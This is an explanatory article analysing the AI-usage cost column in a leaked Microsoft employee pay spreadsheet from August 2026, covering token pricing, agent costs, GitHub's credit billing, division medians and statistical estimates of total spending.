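# The leaked Microsoft pay spreadsheet of August 2026 and what it shows about employees' AI spending

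## The spreadsheet and what was reported from it

In August 2026 Business Insider obtained a spreadsheet in which Microsoft employees anonymously compare their pay. That year's version had a new column for the dollar value of the AI tools each person had used at work, a cost that Microsoft bears. About 350 employees had filled it in. Their median entry was about $300 for 28 days, and the highest was $28,000. TNW's *Microsoft staff are burning a median $300 a month on AI* (2026) was one of many articles that relayed these figures.

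Microsoft had 223,000 employees on June 30, 2026, so the AI entries come from roughly one employee in 640, and those employees chose to take part. Ynetnews' *$28,000 per employee in 28 days* nonetheless treated the entries as a glimpse of how expensive heavy AI use can become at a large technology company. Business Insider compared the AI figures with bonuses, raises and promotions, and found no meaningful link.

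### How the spreadsheet works

Employees fill in the spreadsheet voluntarily and anonymously, and it has no official standing at Microsoft. At the time of the leak, the 2026 version held nearly 600 entries from people who said they worked for Microsoft in the United States, according to *微软员工自曝AI账单* (2026) on 东方财富网, a Chinese financial website. They gave their base salary, annual raise, cash bonus and stock award. People Matters' *Internal Microsoft compensation data leaked, offering rare look into employee pay* also breaks the entries down by business unit and level, Microsoft's numbered grade of seniority. Levels start at 59, and senior positions start at 63.

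The new column had the heading "AI $ Usage Per Month". Employees were asked to enter the amount from an internal tool that Microsoft had begun to offer them, which tracks their AI use and its cost. The reported amounts cover 28 days rather than a full month, so a year has about 13 such periods. About 250 of the people who shared their pay left the AI column empty, perhaps because they did not have the tool or did not bother.

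The spreadsheet appears in August because of Microsoft's pay calendar. Benzinga's *Microsoft's New AI Org Engineers Get Paid The Highest* reports that in 2024, performance reviews took place earlier in the year and most employees learned their new pay in August. If people in 2026 entered their AI use and their new pay at the same time, most of the AI figures describe July and August.

Employees share their pay mainly to find out whether they are paid fairly. The form that collected entries in 2020 urged them to contribute "so your coworkers can determine if they're being underpaid", as quoted in Slashdot's *Leaked Salary Spreadsheet Reveals Microsoft Employee Earnings for a Second Year* (2020). Microsoft committed to publishing salary ranges in all its US job postings by January 2023, but those ranges don't show current employees what raises, bonuses or stock awards their colleagues received.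 The company has also dropped the question about pay from its internal staff survey, according to TNW's *Microsoft employees built their own pay spreadsheet, and it shows two companies*.

### Earlier editions

Spreadsheets of this kind have circulated at Microsoft since at least 2019. That year, close to 400 of the company's 144,000 employees entered their pay in a Google Sheet that grew out of a private Facebook group for young full-time staff. A former employee gave the online publication OneZero access to the sheet, and a current employee confirmed that it was authentic, according to Anderson's *Leaked spreadsheet shows salary info shared by some Microsoft employees*. In 2020, 310 employees had entered their pay by the last day of August. The form that year already went beyond pay, well before AI was added, with new questions on whether employees were people of color and whether they felt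 marginalized because of their gender or gender identity.

Business Insider reported that women in technical roles had started a separate list, outside the August routine, to document gaps in pay and promotion. It had more than 1,200 entries.

The 2024 edition drew over 500 submissions from people in the United States. It covered salaries, raises, promotions and bonuses, and Business Insider used it to calculate averages for software engineers by level and by division. The 2025 edition had more than 850 entries by August 21, 2025, when Microsoft had 228,000 employees, according to HRKatha's *Microsoft pay data surfaces as employees share compensation online* (2025). Neowin's *Microsoft employees leak details about their salaries* reprinted figures from that edition showing base pay, cash bonus, bonus percentage and stock award for each level, with nothing on AI. The AI column was new in 2026.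 The 2026 edition had fewer entries than the 2025 edition at about the same point in August, but people keep adding rows, so each count applies only to the date it was taken.

Employees recorded these figures for one another in a spreadsheet, which then reached a reporter. Most headlines called this a "leak", which can mislead because nobody took the figures from Microsoft's payroll system.

### The right to discuss pay

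Employees covered by the National Labor Relations Act may discuss their wages with coworkers, the media and the public, and employers may not forbid this or punish anyone for it, according to *Your Right to Discuss Wages*, guidance from the general counsel's office of the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the Act. Washington State, where Microsoft has its headquarters, has a similar rule. Employers there cannot prohibit employees from disclosing or comparing their wages, including benefits, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' policy document *Equal Pay and Opportunities Act* (2022). Neither document addresses whether the same protection extends to employees' AI use, which is not pay.

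### Tokens, agents and GitHub Copilot

The AI tools run on large language models, which read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of one. Providers generally charge for every token that goes into the model and every token that comes out. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft scales back AI tool access as usage costs rise* notes that companies have found their total spending can rise even while the price of a token falls, because people use so many more of them.

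Agents are a large part of the reason two colleagues who both "use AI every day" can consume vastly different amounts. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps and calls a model at each one. Asking a chatbot a question sets off one exchange, while asking an agent to find and repair a fault in a program may set off dozens or hundreds, as the agent reads files, changes them, runs tests and tries again. In *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella, and the head of its AI division, Suleyman, told staff in March 2026 that AI products were moving from answering questions and suggesting code to carrying out tasks of several steps.

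GitHub Copilot is an obvious tool for programmers at Microsoft. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft forms new AI engineering group led by Jay Parikh* (2025) describes it as an AI coding assistant from the company's GitHub unit. Microsoft also uses the Copilot name for products less central to software development, including a consumer chatbot and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works with Office programs and costs $30 a month per user.

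### The divisions named in the data

TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000* lists seven divisions, with medians from $134 in the sales organization to $975 in CoreAI. Outsiders can learn little from the names, and Microsoft reorganized several of the divisions in the months before the spreadsheet circulated.

- CoreAI builds Microsoft's AI platform and its tools for software developers, GitHub Copilot among them. Nadella (2025), in *Introducing CoreAI*, formed it from the existing developer division, the AI platform group and some teams from the chief technology officer's office. Its head is Jay Parikh, formerly of Meta.
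- Cloud and AI is responsible for the cloud infrastructure on which customers run their applications, databases and AI workloads.
- Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing platform. Since Cloud and AI runs the cloud business, the two labels probably overlap, and people in neighboring teams may have chosen different ones.
- Microsoft AI dates from March 2024, when the company hired Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind, to run it. At first it made consumer products such as the Copilot chatbot and the Bing search engine. In March 2026 Microsoft moved Copilot into a single organization for consumers and businesses, so that Suleyman could concentrate on building AI models.
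- Security covers security, compliance, identity and management, in the description that Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces New Security and Engineering Quality Roles* quotes from Nadella. Its priorities include an AI assistant for cybersecurity staff and AI tools that scan code for vulnerabilities, as People Matters' *Microsoft replaces security leaders weeks after announcing 4,800 layoffs* reports.
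- Experiences and Devices mainly covered Windows and Office. Its head, Rajesh Jha, was due to step down on July 1, 2026. In Jha and Nadella, in *Microsoft announces Experiences + Devices leadership changes*, he named four executives who would report directly to Nadella from then on. Employees who chose this label in August were using the name of a division that no longer had a single head.
- Customer and Partner Solutions is Microsoft's global sales organization, as its partner chief Dezen (2025), in *Build, invest, and win together at MCAPS Start for Partners!*, calls it. MCAPS is the company's abbreviation for it.

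The $28,000 entry came from Customer and Partner Solutions, which is surprising for a sales organization. None of the coverage gives the person's job, but they may well have been doing technical work. The commercial business also spans services and developer communities, according to Microsoft's *Judson Althoff posts*, a profile of the executive in charge of it.

### What Microsoft said

A Microsoft spokesperson reportedly responded to the AI figures by saying that the tool was still in early testing. The statement appears in InternetUA's *Працівник Microsoft витратив 28 тисяч доларів на використання ШІ за місяць* (2026), a Ukrainian account that links to the Business Insider article, and on 东方财富网.

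The statement confirms that the tool exists, which lends the column some credibility, since employees had a real number to copy. In the coverage, Microsoft does not confirm the $300 median or the $28,000 entry. The coverage also does not explain how many employees had access to the tool or how the tool calculates a dollar amount. Microsoft could presumably compare the largest entry with its own usage records, but no outlet reports that it did so. The company had not commented on the pay columns when TNW wrote about them, and it did not comment on the 2019 spreadsheet either. Parikh wrote to staff about excessive token use in early August, but that was some weeks before the story appeared.

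A tool that shows costs for each employee may also be harder to introduce elsewhere. TNW pointed out that in Germany a works council, the elected body that represents staff, has a say over any technical system capable of monitoring employees' behavior or performance. German courts apply this rule even if the employer doesn't intend to use the system for monitoring.

### Two errors in the coverage

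Some outlets wrote as if employees paid for the AI themselves. TNW compared the $300 median with the $30 monthly price of Microsoft 365 Copilot and concluded that the median employee was spending ten times as much "on themselves". *Сотрудники Microsoft тратят на ИИ в среднем $300 в месяц* (2026), from the Russian marketing news site Sostav.ru, described the sums as employees' personal expenses. Ynetnews was inconsistent, writing that employees were "spending" the money in an article about the bill Microsoft faces.

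Microsoft pays the bill. The column records AI use at work, measured by a tool Microsoft supplied, and TechRadar's phrase "USD equivalent" comes closer to its meaning. The top entry is also too large for nearly everyone in the spreadsheet to have paid from their own salary. The highest base salary reported at level 67, $280,000, comes to about $21,500 before tax over 28 days.

The other error was crediting the wrong source for the data. Business Insider obtained and analyzed the spreadsheet, and TNW and InternetUA credited Business Insider on August 26. On August 27, TechRadar attributed the figures to Gadget Review, a consumer technology site, and *Microsoft employees face scrutiny over AI spending* (Narayan, 2026) did the same on August 31. Gadget Review had only retold the story in a short article by Edison, *One Microsoft Employee Spent $28,000 on AI in 28 Days*.

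The misattribution matters because the story became more exaggerated as outlets copied it from one another. Edison also claimed in its headline that the company is now "watching everyone", although Microsoft had described a tool in early testing. TechRadar wrote that some workers spend between $10,000 and $28,000 "every month", but each entry covers a single 28-day period. Ynetnews put the cost at $28,000 "per employee" in its headline, a sum that one person out of about 350 had reported.

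## How an employee's AI use becomes a dollar figure

Every amount in the "AI $ Usage Per Month" column starts as a count of tokens. AI companies publish a list price per million tokens for each model, and multiplying the token count by that price gives a dollar value. Microsoft has not published its internal tool's method, but GitHub has published its method for Copilot. Many Microsoft programmers probably use Copilot, so GitHub's rules are the best public guide to what the amounts mean.

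### From tokens to dollars

A model can have up to four prices, depending on how it handles the tokens:

- Input tokens are the text that goes into the model, such as a question, a set of instructions or the contents of a file.
- Cache writes are new input tokens that the provider also stores, so that the model can reuse them without processing them again. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, they cost 1.25 times the ordinary input price, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*.
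- Cached tokens are stored text that the model reuses. They typically cost a tenth of the input price, and on some recent models even less.
- Output tokens are the text the model produces, including any reasoning it goes through before it answers. They usually cost five or six times as much as input.

The formula for the cost, with all prices per million tokens, is:

**Cost = (input tokens × input price + cached tokens × cached price + cache writes × cache-write price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000**

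GitHub's *How model pricing works* lists these prices for each model in Copilot. GitHub converts the total cost into AI credits, its billing unit, at $0.01 per credit.

Researchers use similar formulas. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), which tests ways of shortening the text that agents keep in context, counts a cached token as 0.1 of a new one. It adds the tokens used to summarize an agent's earlier work and leaves out output tokens because it measures only input cost.

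Because the four prices differ so much, the number of tokens alone is a poor guide to cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens returned by an agent's tools raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

### Why agents use so many tokens

A language model doesn't retain anything from earlier calls, so at each step an agent has to send it the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of previous steps, along with anything new. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that Codex, the company's coding agent, sends each new message with the earlier messages and tool calls, so the prompt gets longer as the conversation continues.

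The total number of tokens sent to the model rises much faster than the number of steps. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 2,000. After 50 steps, the agent has sent 3.45 million tokens, although the conversation contains only 118,000. After 100 steps, it has sent 11.9 million, more than three times as many as after 50.

Those assumptions are close to what happens in practice. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers, including themselves, who used Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code for their daily work. When the text sent to the model grew from one step to the next, it grew by about 1,700 to 1,800 tokens on average. An average session had about 80 steps. In a typical step, the model reused about 119,000 cached tokens, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214.

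The software company JetBrains routes its engineers' coding agents through an internal gateway that records the tokens in every call. Agarwal and colleagues analyzed 3.1 million of these calls from the summer of 2026 and found a similar pattern. In the median call, the agent sent the model about 400 times as many tokens as it got back.

Asking a chatbot about code uses far fewer tokens than having an agent work on it. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents built on eight models attempt 500 software repair problems, four times each. On average, these tasks took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code with several exchanges, and about 3,500 times as many as a coding question that the model answered in a single reply.

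The same job can also cost very different amounts. When the same agent attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive attempt typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. Human experts' ratings of a problem's difficulty predicted its token use only weakly. The models' predictions of their own use were also poor, and consistently too low. An employee who hands a task to an agent therefore has little idea how much it will add to their total.

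### How caching lowers the cost

Caching makes long agent sessions far less expensive. In the 100-step example, sending 11.9 million tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol's November input price of $4 per million would cost $47.60 without caching. With caching, the input costs about $5.76, because the provider charges the cache-write price for 218,000 tokens the first time they are sent and the lower cached price whenever they are resent.

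Even at a tenth of the price, cached tokens can make up most of the bill because there are so many of them. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, cached tokens made up 59.5% of the cost at list prices, new input 29.2%, and output 11.2%.

Stored text also expires. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, it promised to keep text in the cache for at least 30 minutes, according to an announcement quoted by Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI. Zhu and colleagues found that most cache misses, where the model has to process old text again, came when a person returned with a new request after a pause. On GPT-5.6 Sol, reading a 200,000-token conversation from the cache costs $0.08, while storing it again after it expires costs $1. A long break can therefore slightly raise an employee's AI spending without any extra work getting done.

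When a prompt to GPT-5.6 Sol exceeds 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI also doubles the input price and raises the output price by 50% for the whole request. An agent that keeps adding to a conversation may pass that threshold without the user noticing.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical session, an agent working on a large programming task uses 10 million cached tokens, 0.5 million cache writes and 0.2 million output tokens over many steps. The cached tokens are mostly the same text, sent repeatedly.

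At the GPT-5.6 Sol prices that GitHub listed in November 2026, the cached tokens cost $4, the cache writes $2.50 and the output $4. The session comes to $10.50, or 1,050 AI credits. On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the same numbers of tokens cost $26.25.

The table shows what this session costs on several models. Prices are in dollars per million tokens and come from GitHub's November list, except in the row for Sol's earlier prices.

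| Model | Cached | Cache write | Output | Cost of the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.02 | $0.25 | $1.20 | $0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $0.20 | $2.50 | $12.00 | $5.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.40 | $5.00 | $20.00 | $10.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol before August 21 | $0.50 | $6.25 | $30.00 | $14.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $0.50 | $6.25 | $25.00 | $13.13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $1.00 | $12.50 | $50.00 | $26.25 |
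| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $40.00 | $15.00 |

The session costs about 46 times as much on Claude Fable 5 as on GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's small model for simpler tasks. The actual gap would differ because models need different numbers of tokens for the same job. Still, a high entry in the spreadsheet may reflect an expensive model as much as heavy use. Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November, is cheaper than Fable 5 for this session, mainly because its cached tokens cost a fifth as much.

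At $10.50 a session, the median entry of $300 covers about 29 sessions in 28 days, or between one and two per working day, which is ordinary for a programmer who uses an agent regularly. The $28,000 entry would take about 2,670 sessions, or 95 a day including weekends. Nobody could follow that many closely, so the person probably ran agents in parallel or unattended, or ran sessions far larger than the one in the example.

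Real sessions vary widely in size. The average session in the data from Zhu and colleagues used about 12.3 million cached tokens, 0.55 million new input tokens and 0.04 million output tokens, so the example is realistic except that it has four to five times as much output. A few very long sessions raised the average cost to $9.70 at the prices then in force, while the median was $0.61. The most expensive 1% cost at least $178 each, and about six $178 sessions a day would reach $28,000 in 28 days. The developers in the study were mostly building and analyzing research systems, so Microsoft employees' sessions may look different.

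### Prices in August

Employees filled in the spreadsheet when GPT-5.6 Sol cost more than in November. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists the old prices as $5 for input, $0.50 for cached tokens and $30 for output. The new prices took effect on August 21, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). The first articles about the spreadsheet appeared on August 26, so any entry they reported covers 28 days, of which at most six came after the price cut.

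At the old prices, with cache writes at 1.25 times the input price, the example session costs $14.13. The median entry then buys about 21 sessions, and the highest entry buys about 71 a day. These numbers are probably closer to the usage behind employees' entries at the time, at least for those who used Sol. According to Ynetnews, Sol had become the default model in GitHub Copilot and in other work at Microsoft.

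OpenAI had already cut the prices of its two smaller GPT-5.6 models on July 30, by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna. The cost of the example session on Luna fell from $2.83 to $0.57. Two employees who used Luna in the same way could therefore have reported very different amounts if one filled in the spreadsheet at the start of August and the other near the end.

Anthropic's prices seem to have been steadier. Outlook Business' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol prices for developers* put Claude Fable 5's August prices at $10 for input and $50 for output, the same as GitHub listed in November.

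These changes would have applied to Copilot users at Microsoft if the internal tool follows GitHub's pricing. When GPT-5.6 became available in Copilot, GitHub said it would bill the models at their provider's list price.

### GitHub's switch to AI credits

Copilot began charging this way on June 1, 2026, less than three months before the spreadsheet became news. Until then, GitHub had counted "premium requests". When it announced the change, GitHub said that a quick question and a coding session in which an agent worked alone for hours could cost a user the same under the old system. It also said that it had absorbed much of the rising cost of running the models and could no longer do so.

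Since June, GitHub has counted input, cached and output tokens and converted them into AI credits. Subscription prices stayed the same. Copilot Business costs $19 per user per month and includes $19 in credits, while Copilot Enterprise costs $39 and includes $39. For existing business customers, GitHub raised the included credits to $30 and $70 from June through August to ease the transition.

Code completions, the suggestions that appear while a programmer types, consume no credits, so a programmer who accepts them all day but never opens a chat or starts an agent would show no AI spend. Automated code review does consume credits. GitHub estimates that a single review typically costs between $0.05 and $25, depending on how thorough it is. Each review also uses computing time that GitHub bills separately from the credits.

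The change let companies put a dollar value on each person's use. Under premium requests, a company could see how many requests someone had made, but the count was a poor measure of how much computing those requests had needed.

### Usage reports over 28 days

GitHub also gives companies reports on how many credits each employee has used. GitHub's *AI credits consumed per user now in the Copilot usage metrics API* describes a one-day report and a 28-day report. Each gives a person's total across all Copilot activity, without a breakdown by model or feature. Dividing the credits by 100 gives the dollar value.

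GitHub calls the total "a metrics signal for analyzing consumption, not a billed total". The total differs from the bill because the credits included in each subscription go into a common pool, and the company pays $0.01 for each further credit only when the pool is empty, according to GitHub's guidance on company spending.

Suppose a company has 100 Copilot Enterprise subscriptions, which give it a monthly pool of credits worth $3,900. One employee uses $2,000 in credits and the other 99 use $10 each. The total is $2,990, so the company pays nothing beyond its subscriptions, even though the report shows $2,000 next to one employee's name.

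The spreadsheet's AI entries use the same 28-day window as GitHub's reports, which suggests that Microsoft's internal tool takes its figures from those reports. Microsoft has not said which data the tool uses.

The 28-day period supports the link. GitHub's *Copilot users can now see AI credits used per billing cycle* describes a settings page where Copilot users can see their own total for the current billing cycle. The 28-day reports go to administrators. A tool built on those reports would give employees a 28-day figure, which they could not have copied from their own settings page.

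The match could also be a coincidence. Usage statistics commonly cover 28 days because that period always contains four of each day of the week, which makes periods easy to compare. Microsoft could also have built something like the JetBrains gateway, which records the model, tokens and cost of every call that passes through it, whichever agent made the call. Such a tool could cover AI products that GitHub's reports leave out, though the JetBrains gateway does not record chatbot use.

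How to interpret the entries depends on which products the tool counts. If it counts only Copilot, an employee who did most of their AI work elsewhere would report too little spending. If it counts several products, a programmer's entry and a salesperson's may reflect spending on quite different ones.

### List price and what Microsoft actually pays

An entry of $300 most likely means that the employee used $300 worth of AI at list prices. Microsoft's real cost may differ, because it depends on what the company spends on computing and whether it could have sold the same capacity to customers.

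The cost of computing includes chips, data centers and electricity. Microsoft may also owe the developer a fee when employees use another company's model, such as Claude Fable 5. Neither Microsoft nor GitHub has published these costs for employees' AI use. Providers generally try to charge more for AI than it costs to run, so the cost of computing is probably below the list price, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

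Prices can also change when the cost of computing does not. On August 21, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the example session 26% cheaper. An employee who did the same work on August 20 and August 22 would have spent less on the second day, though the work presumably took just as much computing. OpenAI described the new price as promotional and guaranteed it only until November 21. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* had discussed how better models help the company run AI more cheaply. At that time, OpenAI lowered the prices of Terra and Luna but not of Sol.

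A price can be too low to cover the cost, too. GitHub admitted as much about the premium requests it abandoned in June.

The revenue Microsoft gives up depends on how busy its data centers are. If an employee's agent runs on chips that would otherwise be idle, Microsoft loses no sales. If the chips are fully booked and a customer has to wait, Microsoft loses what that customer would have paid, which may be close to the list price, or well below it if the customer gets a discount. In that case, the lost revenue is the full cost of the employee's use. Adding the cost of running the chips would overstate it, because Microsoft would have had to run them for the customer too.

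The AI use listed at $28,000 could therefore have cost Microsoft close to that amount or much less, depending on the hour, the model and customer demand. List prices are still useful for comparing employees who used the tools at about the same time.

### Why a Copilot subscription is a poor yardstick

The $30 Microsoft 365 Copilot subscription that TNW used for comparison is a flat monthly fee, so a customer pays the same for someone who opens the assistant once a month as for someone who uses it all day. *Microsoft will charge you $30 per month to use A.I. tools* (Bass, 2023) reported that Microsoft announced the fee in July 2023 as an addition to what most business customers already paid for Office. TNW's comparison makes the median employee look like an extreme user, but the fee doesn't measure how much a typical user uses the assistant.

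A flat fee is therefore a poor measure of how much AI a subscriber uses. Some may use $2 worth at list prices and others $100 worth, and the seller can still make money if the light users make up for the heavy ones. The spreadsheet's entries go up with every step an agent takes, so they aren't directly comparable to a subscription price.

People use Microsoft 365 Copilot largely to draft documents, summarize meetings and answer email, which usually takes far fewer tokens than having an agent work through a large program.

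Copilot Enterprise, GitHub's $39 subscription for programmers, is a somewhat better comparison because its credits measure use in the same way. The $300 median is nearly eight times the $39 in credits normally included with a subscription, and a little over four times the $70 that GitHub included from June through August. By that measure, the median employee in the spreadsheet used well over the standard allowance, though companies that pool their credits expect some people to exceed it.

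GitHub also offers companies a dashboard that shows the monthly cost of Copilot per developer, based on credits used, as a percentage of developer pay, according to its guide to Copilot's usage metrics. The employer picks a pay range, and GitHub cautions that the results are estimates.

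## What the entries show by division, and how far they can be trusted

Customer and Partner Solutions had both the lowest median and the highest single entry of any division in the spreadsheet. The table shows the medians and highest entries that TechRadar published.

| Division | Median | Highest reported entry | Highest entry ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreAI | $975 | $16,000 | 16 |
| Security | $526 | $10,000 | 19 |
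| Microsoft AI | $490 | not published | – |
| Cloud and AI | $325 | $15,000 | 46 |
| Experiences and Devices | $250 | not published | – |
| Azure | $241 | not published | – |
| Customer and Partner Solutions | $134 | $28,000 | 209 |

The list may leave out some divisions. According to TNW, employees at Xbox, Microsoft's games business, entered their pay in the same spreadsheet, but the list has no median for AI spending at Xbox.

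The ranking mostly fits the work people do. CoreAI employs many programmers, who can give agents long tasks. Security may rank second because a model has to read a great deal of code to scan it for vulnerabilities. Most people in Customer and Partner Solutions, the sales organization, presumably use AI for shorter jobs, such as drafting email.

OpenAI's data on its own staff show a similar divide. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares employees' monthly output tokens in November 2025 and June 2026. The median researcher produced more than 50 times as many in June as in November, while the median employee in a legal role produced 13 times as many.

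Even CoreAI's employees used much less AI than OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organization used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges developers. At Microsoft AI, which also builds models, the median was $490 over 28 days. The difference is partly because OpenAI doesn't limit how much AI its employees use.

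An employee's division is a poor guide to how much AI they use, because use varies far more within divisions than between them. CoreAI's median is about seven times that of Customer and Partner Solutions. But *Microsoft Tokenmaxxing King Spent $28,000 on AI in a Single Month* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a few employees used more than $10,000 worth of AI while others, sometimes in the same department, used only tens of dollars' worth.

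### Why the median hides the total

The median depends only on the middle of the list. If the employee at the top had entered $1,000 instead of $28,000, the median would still be about $300, but the total, which Microsoft has to budget for, would be $27,000 lower.

To get from the entries to a total, one needs the mean, the sum of all entries divided by their number. Nobody has published it, but the reported figures set a minimum. The $28,000 entry alone adds $80 to the mean of 350 entries. Half of the entries, 175, lie at or above the median. Four of those are the highest entries in the table, and the other 171 must be at least $300 each. Even if everyone in the lower half had used no AI at all, the mean would be:

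**($28,000 + $16,000 + $15,000 + $10,000 + 171 × $300) ÷ 350 ≈ $344**

The total is therefore at least about $120,300. Multiplying the median by 350 gives $105,000, which is too low.

The true mean is surely well above $344, because the minimum assumes that almost everyone in the upper half spent exactly $300. The exact figure depends on the other 346 entries, which no outlet has published. A lognormal distribution, a standard model for lopsided quantities such as incomes, allows a rough estimate. This model is symmetric around the median in ratios rather than differences, so an employee is as likely to spend less than a fifth of the median as more than five times the median.

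Suppose that $16,000, $15,000 and $10,000 were the second-, third- and fourth-highest entries. A lognormal curve with a median of $300, fitted to those three amounts, puts about two-thirds of all entries between $64 and $1,400. It also predicts a lowest entry of about $3 and a highest of about $27,500. Both predictions are close to the real extremes, which the fit did not use. InternetUA reports that the amounts start at a few dollars, and the highest was $28,000.

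On this curve, the mean is about $1,000, more than three times the median, and about four in five employees would have spent less than the mean. The 350 employees would together have used about $350,000 worth of AI in 28 days. The top tenth would account for roughly 60% of that total, and the lower half for 6%.

This estimate of the mean depends heavily on a few large entries. The mean would be higher if the spreadsheet contains other entries between $10,000 and $16,000 that the press did not mention, and lower if some of the large entries are wrong.

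AI spending is at least as uneven between companies. SemiAnalysis' *Tokenbudgeting* cites data from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software. The median Ramp customer spends $136 per employee per year on AI, while one at the 90th percentile spends about $7,300 and one at the 99th almost $90,000.

### The $28,000 entry

A division can easily have both the lowest median and the highest entry, because one heavy user can set the maximum while barely affecting the median. Customer and Partner Solutions probably includes both salespeople who occasionally ask a chatbot for help and technical staff who run agents.

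Johnston and colleagues found such a mix among OpenAI's business customers. Only 17.3% of users on business accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, but it produced 63.3% of the output tokens that these accounts generated across Codex and ChatGPT. In a group like that, the median user hardly uses agents, even though agent users generate most of the tokens.

The $28,000 entry is harder to verify. TechRadar called it "either an extreme or a mistake", and either could have several explanations.

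The employee may have used that much AI on purpose. At $1,000 a day, the employee used more than the median OpenAI researcher but far less than the $7,000 a day that OpenAI reports for its 90th percentile. More than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week, so running several is no longer rare.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burns through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* describes an extreme case, in which a team of three people ran about 100 Codex agents for an open-source project. The agents reviewed proposed code changes, looked for security flaws and wrote fixes. Over 30 days they made 7.6 million requests and used 603 billion tokens. The $1.3 million works out to about $13,000 per agent, so two or three agents working at the same pace would cost $28,000 in 28 days.

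The person might not have been a programmer either. 404 Media's *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* reports that in many cases non-technical staff are the ones using up tokens, on tasks that require no special expertise. Even an accurate entry might not represent useful work, since some employees may have used AI just to raise their token counts. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* calls this practice at Microsoft "full-force tokenmaxxing".

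The cost could also have been an accident. An agent can get stuck repeating the same steps, or a scheduled job can keep starting new agents after its owner forgets about it. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes an AI consultant as saying that a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That is a secondhand anecdote about an unnamed company, so it is weak evidence of the amount.

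A single task that went badly would not be enough. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) had a coding agent repeat tasks with identical instructions and found that token use typically differed by a factor of only 1.34. In Bai and colleagues' study, the gaps were wider on problems that used many tokens, but even the 30-fold extreme would raise the cost of the example session to only about $420 at the prices in force for most of August. A runaway process would have had to continue for days or involve many agents. A fleet the size of OpenClaw's, which cost almost $20,000 on one day, could do it quickly.

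If this happened, the entry is accurate but says little about what the employee normally uses. The next 28 days might have cost $100.

An extra zero could just as easily have turned $2,800 into $28,000. The employee may also have entered the total for a team, or for a longer period than 28 days. Or they may have copied AI credits into a column meant for dollars, in which case the true amount would be $280, which is close to the median. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but GitHub's own reports are in credits, and the internal tool was new.

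Finally, the entry could be a joke. The spreadsheet is anonymous, so nobody would face any consequences for making up a number.

The other large entries make the $28,000 entry more believable, though they don't prove it, because they suggest that $28,000 is unremarkable as the highest figure on the whole list. If spending follows the lognormal curve based on the large entries in CoreAI, Cloud and AI, and Security, the highest of 350 entries should be about $27,500, though chance could easily make it $18,000 or $40,000.

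This entry is 209 times the median for Customer and Partner Solutions. If the division's amounts varied as widely as those in the whole spreadsheet, an entry that large would turn up only about once in 3,500. Either this person did very different work from most colleagues, or the number is wrong. Since the division has technical staff and agents can easily cost this much, real use seems somewhat more likely than a mistake, whether or not the employee meant to spend that much.

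If the employee meant to type $2,800, the median would still be about $300, but the lowest possible mean would fall from $344 to $272.

### Who filled in the column

If Microsoft had picked the 350 employees at random, the true median would very probably lie between the 45th and 55th percentiles of their answers, or about $245 to $370 on the lognormal curve. A random sample of 350 would be nearly as good for a company ten times the size. The main problem with the data is therefore not that 350 people are only 0.16% of Microsoft's 223,000 employees, although that is the most common objection.

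The entries are not a random sample, because employees chose whether to open the spreadsheet, enter their pay and fill in the AI column. At each step, those who continued may differ from those who didn't. TNW noted that employees with unusually good or bad pay have more reason to take part than those in the middle. All of the entries come from the United States, so they are not evidence about employees elsewhere.

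The AI column is probably biased upward. An employee who runs agents every day is more likely to have tried the new tracking tool and to be curious how others compare. Someone who used $4 worth of AI may have seen no point in entering it. Heavy users may have kept quiet once managers started to warn about costs, which could bias the column downward, but anonymity reduces that risk.

Suppose employees who had used more than $300 worth of AI were twice as likely to fill in the column as those who had used less. The true median would then be about $180 on the lognormal curve. If they were five times as likely, it would be about $130. Such bias could make the $300 figure misleading, but it would have to be very strong for the true median to be only a few dollars.

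The roughly 250 people who left the AI column empty create more uncertainty. The median for the full list of about 600 people would be at about the 14th percentile of the reported amounts if those 250 had all used very little AI, and at about the 86th if they had all used a great deal.

| What the 250 people used | Percentile of the reported amounts at which the median for all 600 falls | Rough amount on the lognormal curve |
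|---|---|---|
| Less than nearly everyone who reported | 14th | $60 |
| Half used nothing, half used as much as those who reported | 37th | $180 |
| About as much as those who reported | 50th | $300 |
| More than nearly everyone who reported | 86th | $1,600 |

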